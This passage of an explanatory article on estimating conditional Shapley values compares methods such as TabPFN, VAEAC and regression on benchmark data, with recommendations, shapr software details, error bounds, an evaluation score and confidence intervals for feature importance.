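| TabPFN | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

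The methods in the last four rows fit a separate regression for each coalition. CatBoost uses boosted decision trees, and the TabPFN row is for a version that its developers also trained on real data.

TabPFN was best for the abalone and diabetes models, whose predictions vary smoothly with the features. Tree-based regressions did better for the wine and income models, which are built from decision trees and so have predictions that change in jumps. The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse in such cases. That is fair for income but not for wine, where TabPFN scored 0.129 and random forests scored 0.071. Other versions of TabPFN scored between 0.130 and 0.145 on the wine data, and the worst of them did no better than ignoring dependence between features.

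TabPFN was much faster, however. For the eight-feature abalone model, it took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for VAEAC. For incomes, it took three days, compared with 35 days for CatBoost and 98 for random forests. TabPFN normally averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. With only one prediction, the income run took 11 hours and scored almost the same. These comparisons somewhat overstate TabPFN's speed advantage, because it ran on a graphics processor while the other methods were timed on ordinary processors.

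The paper also reports results from using TabPFN once for all coalitions. Simply marking the unknown columns as missing worked badly, with scores of about 5 or more on the abalone data, probably because whole missing columns were rare in TabPFN's artificial training data. Adding examples with missing columns to the table helped a lot, especially with a separate table for each coalition size. This approach was still usually less accurate than separate regressions, and it was slower.

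In simulations with eight Gaussian features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. The Gaussian method was more accurate, but it had the advantage of assuming the correct distribution.

### Which method suits which data

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* ends with recommendations, which appeared before the work on TabPFN:

| Situation | Recommended method |
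|---|---|
| Features almost independent | Independence |
| Distribution approximately known | A method that assumes this distribution, such as the Gaussian |
| Distribution unknown | VAEAC, or separate regressions |
| Strong dependence | Separate regressions, such as projection pursuit |
| Many predictions to explain, or a slow model | Regression |
| Several models of the same data | Sampling, with the same draws for every model |
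| Too many features for separate regressions | VAEAC, or one regression for all coalitions |

If regression is used, the study advises choosing the same type as the model being explained. Results on the real datasets support this. Random forests best explained the random forest for wine, and CatBoost best explained the CatBoost model for incomes. Separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in 1.9 seconds for the diabetes model, which is linear, but on the wine data they scored 0.146, about the same as the independence method.

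This advice seems the most useful on the list, because users always know what type of model they have but seldom know how their features are distributed. It is still only a rule of thumb, because the conditional expectation of a linear model need not be linear, as we saw earlier.

The evidence for the other recommendations is weaker. The main simulations used eight Gaussian features, which favours methods that assume a Gaussian distribution. When the study repeated the simulations with a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method did worse, and VAEAC was generally second only to the method that assumed the correct distribution. The study also tuned the regressions but not the sampling methods. With only 100 training cases, the independence method became relatively more accurate, because the dependence between features is hard to learn from so little data.

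### Software

The shapr package for R implements most of these methods. Version 1.0.8, which Jullum and colleagues described in 2025, offers the independence, empirical, Gaussian, copula, decision-tree and VAEAC methods, and a method that counts frequencies when all features are categorical. It can also fit a separate regression for each coalition or a single regression for all of them, using any type of regression in parsnip, a general R package for fitting models. It does not include vine copulas, although the developers of the vine copula method had planned to add them. A companion package, shaprpy, makes the same methods available in Python.

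Users have to choose the method themselves, but they can let the package set the number of coalitions to evaluate. It starts with a small sample, estimates how uncertain the Shapley values are, and adds coalitions until the uncertainty is small compared with the differences between those values. This accounts only for the error from sampling coalitions. If the estimates of m(S) come from the wrong distribution, the process will converge to the wrong Shapley values.

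Among the other packages that Jullum and colleagues reviewed, only shapiq, a Python library, has a method for conditional values, a simple tree-based regression.

### Patient histories

Dependence between features matters in medical records, but it can be hard to model. Dynamic survival models predict how likely a patient is to survive to various future dates, and update the prediction after each visit. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains such predictions by treating each measurement in each time period as a separate feature. A patient with 18 measurements in each of ten periods would have 180 features, and most measurements would depend strongly on their own earlier values. If we ignore this dependence and splice two patients' records together, a blood value may jump back and forth between visits in a way that no real patient's would.

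Their conditional method, Temporal DynSHAP, draws unknown measurements from a linear model with normally distributed noise:

x_f(t) = w · x(t − 1) + b + noise

Here x_f(t) is measurement f in period t, and x(t − 1) contains all the measurements from the previous period. The method draws unknown values in the first period independently of the known ones.

Anokhina and colleagues tested the conditional method on artificial patients, using two neural networks that predict survival. For DySurv, the typical error in the Shapley values was 0.0032 with the conditional method and 0.0064 with their marginal version of Kernel SHAP. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the conditional method's error was 0.0273, slightly higher than the 0.0265 for random numbers, while the marginal version's was 0.0135. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relationships in the data.

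The formula also uses information in only one direction. If we know a patient's blood value at the third visit but not at the second, the draw for the second visit ignores the third, even though the two are probably similar. The draws therefore don't follow the full conditional distribution, even if every relationship in the data is linear. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has a similar flaw, because a known feature can't affect the weights at splits above it.

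In records of 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, the marginal method gave almost all the credit for Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions to the most recent measurements, while the conditional method gave more to earlier ones. When a measurement changes slowly, its earlier values carry much of the same information as the latest one, so a doctor could wrongly conclude from the marginal explanation that the patient's history hardly matters.

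## How accurate are the estimates, and how can they be checked?

Averaging over recorded cases that exactly match the explained one fails when a feature value is unique, because the only match is then the explained case itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that if every feature value is unique, each of the n features gets the same Shapley value, (f(x) − E[f(X)])/n, whatever the model does with it. This is because the first feature we learn accounts for the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction, the others add nothing, and each feature comes first equally often.

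At the ice-cream stall, we could record light and temperature to so many decimals that no reading repeats, while the model still distinguishes only sunny from dull and warm from cold. In a sunny, cold hour, the prediction is 1 above average. Exact matching on either reading finds only that hour, so each feature gets 0.5. If the extra decimals are pure noise, the correct shares are still 16.5 and −15.5.

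Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model gives body mass index about 80 times the weight of blood pressure. They point out that a tiny amount of noise in the patients' data would still make all ten features' shares equal.

Sundararajan and Najmi's remedy is smoothing, which counts patients as matching if they differ by less than, say, 0.1 standard deviations on each known feature. This stops tiny amounts of noise from mattering, but few patients match on several features. Of the roughly 330 patients in the training data, about 26 would match an average patient on one normally distributed feature, two on two independent features, and usually none on three. Widening the limit to 0.2 raises these numbers to about 52, 8 and 1, but the matches are less similar. The two limits gave visibly different shares, and Sundararajan and Najmi knew of no rule for choosing between them.

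The example is a strong argument against exact matching but a weaker one against the conditional definition, which refers to the whole population rather than a sample. The lack of a rule is the more serious objection, because every estimator involves a choice of this kind.

### From coalition values to Shapley values

If every estimated coalition value is within e of the true value, an incremental contribution, which is the difference between two coalition values, is off by at most 2e. A Shapley value is a weighted average of incremental contributions, so it is also off by at most 2e. If the values of the empty and full coalitions are exact, the maximum error in a Shapley value falls to 2e(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of features. This is e for two features and 1.8e for ten.

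An error this large requires every estimated coalition value to be too high when the coalition includes the feature and too low when it doesn't. Other errors can cancel. For example, if the estimated values of sunshine alone and warmth alone are both 3 too high, sunshine adds 20 instead of 17 when we learn it first and 3 instead of 6 when we learn it second, so its share is still 11.5. In general, an equal error in all coalitions between the empty and full ones cancels, because it raises each feature's contribution when the feature comes first and lowers it by the same amount when the feature comes last. Errors that differ between coalition sizes also cancel, as long as all coalitions of the same size have the same error.

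Independent random errors in the coalition values mostly average out in the Shapley values. With ten features, if each coalition value has a typical error of e, a Shapley value has a typical error of about 0.16e. Three quarters of the variance in that error comes from just two of the 1,022 estimated coalitions, the feature alone and all the features except that one. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) finds a similar pattern for games in general. The error in the Shapley values can reach the paper's worst-case bound, but only if an adversary chooses where to put the errors in the coalition values. When those errors are spread fairly evenly, the average error in the Shapley values is small.

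Errors in coalition values are rarely independent, because the values all come from the same training data and often from the same assumed distribution. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) bounds the error that comes from estimating a coalition value with only K draws. For outputs between 0 and 1, this error averages at most √(π/(2K)), or about 0.04 with 1,000 draws. The rest of the error comes from drawing from the wrong distribution, and is more likely to push many coalition values in the same direction.

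### A score that needs no true values

The earlier comparisons on real data scored each method by the squared difference between its estimates of m(S) and the full predictions, averaged over coalitions and test cases. To see why this works without the true values, let m̂(S) be an estimate. Then

f(X) − m̂(S) = [f(X) − m(S)] + [m(S) − m̂(S)]

When we square both sides and average over all cases, the product of the two brackets averages to zero, as in the earlier variance split. This leaves

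E[(f(X) − m̂(S))²] = E[(f(X) − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − m̂(S))²]

The first term on the right is the variance that remains when the coalition's features are known, and it is the same for every estimator. The second is the estimator's mean squared error, so an estimator with a lower left side is closer to the true m(S). Frye and colleagues proposed this score, and Jullum and colleagues include it in shapr's output as MSE_v.

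We know the true values at the stall, so we can check how well the score works. The second column gives the average score for sunshine alone and warmth alone, and the last column gives the average absolute error in the Shapley values over all hours.

| Method | Score | Estimator's own part | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional values | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| TreeSHAP, warmth first | 83.25 | 11.25 | 2.25 |
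| TreeSHAP, sunshine first | 101.25 | 29.25 | 3.75 |
| Marginal | 112.5 | 40.5 | 2.4 |

The marginal values have the worst score but only the second-largest Shapley error, because in the most common hours their errors for sunshine and warmth have the same sign and partly cancel. TreeSHAP gets one coalition exactly right, so its error in the other does not cancel.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* computed both measures in its simulations, where the true Shapley values were known. The relationship between them was fairly linear, so methods with low scores usually had small Shapley errors. The two rankings were very similar but not identical. Jullum and colleagues call the score a "decent evaluation metric", which seems fair for comparing methods that differ a lot, but I wouldn't rely on it to choose between two with nearly equal scores.

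The lowest possible score is also unknown on real data. In the stall example we know that a perfect method scores 72, but a user who sees only 83.25 can't tell how much of it is avoidable. The difference between two scores gives a lower limit on the worse method's error. For the seven-feature abalone model, the independence method scored 8.679 and TabPFN scored 1.136. Apart from chance variation in the test cases, the independence method's mean squared error is therefore at least 7.5, which means a typical error of at least 2.7 in the model's units. TabPFN's typical error could be anything from zero to a little over 1 in the same units, so its lower score doesn't establish that it is accurate.

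The score weights all coalitions in the average equally, so most of it comes from coalitions that matter little to any one Shapley value. With ten features, 89% of the coalitions in the average contain three to seven features. The two coalitions that matter most to a feature's Shapley value are the feature alone and all the other features together, and they count no more than the rest.

We also have to compute the score on new cases. If we score exact matching on its own training data and every value is unique, each estimate equals the prediction, so the score is a perfect zero. Sundararajan and Najmi had no rule for choosing the amount of smoothing, but with new cases we can try several amounts and keep the one that scores best.

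The score can't be used to judge estimates for a single prediction. The product of the two brackets averages to zero over many cases but is not zero in every case, so in a single case the estimate nearest to the prediction gets the best score, even if it is wrong. In the earlier example of a sunny, cold hour, the correct value for sunshine misses the prediction by 16, while the overall average misses it by only 1.

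A better check is to collect new cases with similar known values and compare their average prediction with the estimate. Over many new sunny hours, the predictions should average 36. This works well for one or two known features, but for larger coalitions we soon run out of similar cases.

### Confidence intervals for overall importance

We need a confidence interval to judge how far an estimate might be from the truth, because a low score doesn't measure this. The interval is a range calculated to contain the true value in a chosen share of repeated samples, such as 95%. Its coverage is the share of samples in which it actually contains the true value.

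Gnasso constructs such intervals in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* for a feature's importance across all predictions, measured by the variance it recovers. This requires estimating (f(x) − m(S))² for many cases and coalitions. The obvious estimate averages the outputs over B draws of the unknown features and squares the average's distance from f(x). This estimate is too high on average by the conditional variance of the output divided by B, because squaring turns the random noise in the average into a positive error.

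For a sunny, warm hour with only sunshine known, the correct squared distance is (40 − 36)² = 16. A single draw gives an output of 40 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, so the squared distance averages 0.2 × 400 = 80, which is too high by the conditional variance, 64. Averaging 20 draws reduces the excess to 64 / 20 = 3.2. Over all cases, using 20 draws inflates every importance by 5%. Collecting more cases narrows the interval but doesn't remove this bias.

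Gnasso removes it by splitting the draws into two independent batches with averages a and b, and using the product

(f(x) − a) × (f(x) − b)

The noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the product is right on average. With one draw in each batch, the product is 400 if both draws give 20, which has probability 0.04, and zero otherwise, so its average is 16, the correct value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* presents a similar, independently developed correction for marginal values.

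The method splits the data into three parts and estimates the features' distribution for each part from the other two, so that no case influences its own estimate. It then averages the results over all cases and computes the standard error of that average in the usual way.

Gnasso tested the intervals on a linear model with five independent Gaussian features, weighted 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With 500 cases, the 95% intervals had coverage between 0.91 and 0.96, which is consistent with 0.95 given only 100 repetitions. But the conditional and marginal definitions agree when features are independent, so we need conditional values least in this case.

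When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 0.73 and 0.68. More data made it worse, as a separate run for the first feature shows:

| Cases | Coverage | Reported standard error | Actual spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

According to Gnasso, conditional distributions become hard to estimate when features are almost copies of each other. The recommended remedies are to group such features or to estimate the standard error by resampling the data.

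The spreads seem to have a simpler cause, which is that the method samples 30 random orders of the features. With a correlation of 0.9, feature 1 recovers 8.41 of the variance if we learn it before feature 2, but only 0.76 if we learn it after. Its true importance is the average, 4.585. If each of the three parts of the data uses one set of 30 orders for all its cases, there are 90 orders. The share of these in which feature 1 comes before feature 2 will typically differ from one half by 0.053, which shifts the estimate by about 0.40 however many cases there are. Combining this shift with the reported standard errors gives predicted spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual ones.

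If this is right, the problem is easy to fix. Pairing each order with its reverse would put feature 1 before feature 2 exactly half the time, and with five features one could use all 32 coalitions. Gnasso tested other numbers of orders and found little difference, but only with independent features, where the order doesn't matter in a linear model.

### When the dependence model is wrong

These intervals are also valid only if the estimated distribution is close to the true one. Gnasso tested a mismatch by generating two features that depend on each other most strongly at low values, then fitting a Gaussian copula, which treats high and low values alike. Coverage for the two features was 0.80 and 0.88. Using too few orders may also have lowered coverage, since the two features were strongly dependent.

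Gnasso also proves a limit on the bias:

|true importance − importance under the fitted model| ≤ 2C√(2D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the true copula is from the closest one the fitted model allows. The constant is C = 2M(2M + L), where M is the largest absolute output and L limits how much a coalition value can change when the distribution changes. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that two distributions with a small divergence give similar probabilities to any event. Averages of a bounded output are then also close, and so are the importances calculated from them.

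The bound correctly implies that the bias disappears as the dependence model approaches the truth, but its value is rarely useful. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, we can take L = 2, and the bound becomes 16√(2D). No importance can exceed 1 in this case, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.002. Treating two Gaussian features as independent when their correlation is just 0.06 produces a divergence of about that size. We also can't calculate D without knowing the true copula.

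### Why one prediction is harder

Overall importance is an average over all cases, so errors for individual cases partly cancel. To explain one prediction, we need m(S) at a single point, and only cases with similar known values help much in estimating it. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. With standard local regression on a smooth function, it takes almost six times as much for one known feature and 64 times as much for eight.

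Assuming a distribution such as the Gaussian avoids this, but an interval based on that assumption doesn't account for the error if the assumption is wrong.

*Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022; final version 2025) comes closest to a solution. It studies two estimators. One fits a separate regression for each coalition, and the other fits a single regression on all the features and averages it over the conditional distribution of the features outside the coalition. Both converge as fast as any method can for smooth functions, but the second has a larger bias because a regression on many features has to smooth heavily, which is too much for small coalitions.

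Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution often performed poorly with limited data, so Miftachov and colleagues use a wild bootstrap, which creates many artificial datasets by keeping the features unchanged and multiplying each regression error by a random number. The spread of the estimates across these datasets determines the interval. They report good coverage in simulations and apply the method to vehicle prices.

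However, their coalition value is E[Y | X_S], the expected outcome, rather than the expected output of a given model. The intervals therefore describe what determines car prices, not how accurately we have explained a particular model's prediction. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* notes that the method needs either a regression for every subset of features or known conditional densities. It leaves confidence intervals based on conditional values to future work.

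Other recent papers put ranges around individual Shapley values, but the ranges mean different things:

- *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the bootstrap to construct confidence sets for local importance in models of how treatment effects vary between people. The sets cover a simplified version of the importance curve, which can be far from the true one.
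- *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) computes 95% credible intervals from Bayesian models, which provide many plausible versions of f instead of one. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the model, whereas we want to explain a model that we already have.
- Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how much Shapley values could change if a few extra cases fell into the leaves of the trees. The result measures robustness and has no stated probability of containing the true value.
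- *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) constructs intervals for whole types of input, such as all of a patient's images, rather than for single features.

None of these gives a confidence interval for the conditional Shapley values of a fixed model's prediction. The standard deviations that shapr reports measure only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions, though users could easily mistake them for such an interval. When the package evaluates every coalition, this sampling uncertainty disappears, even if the estimates of m(S) are poor.
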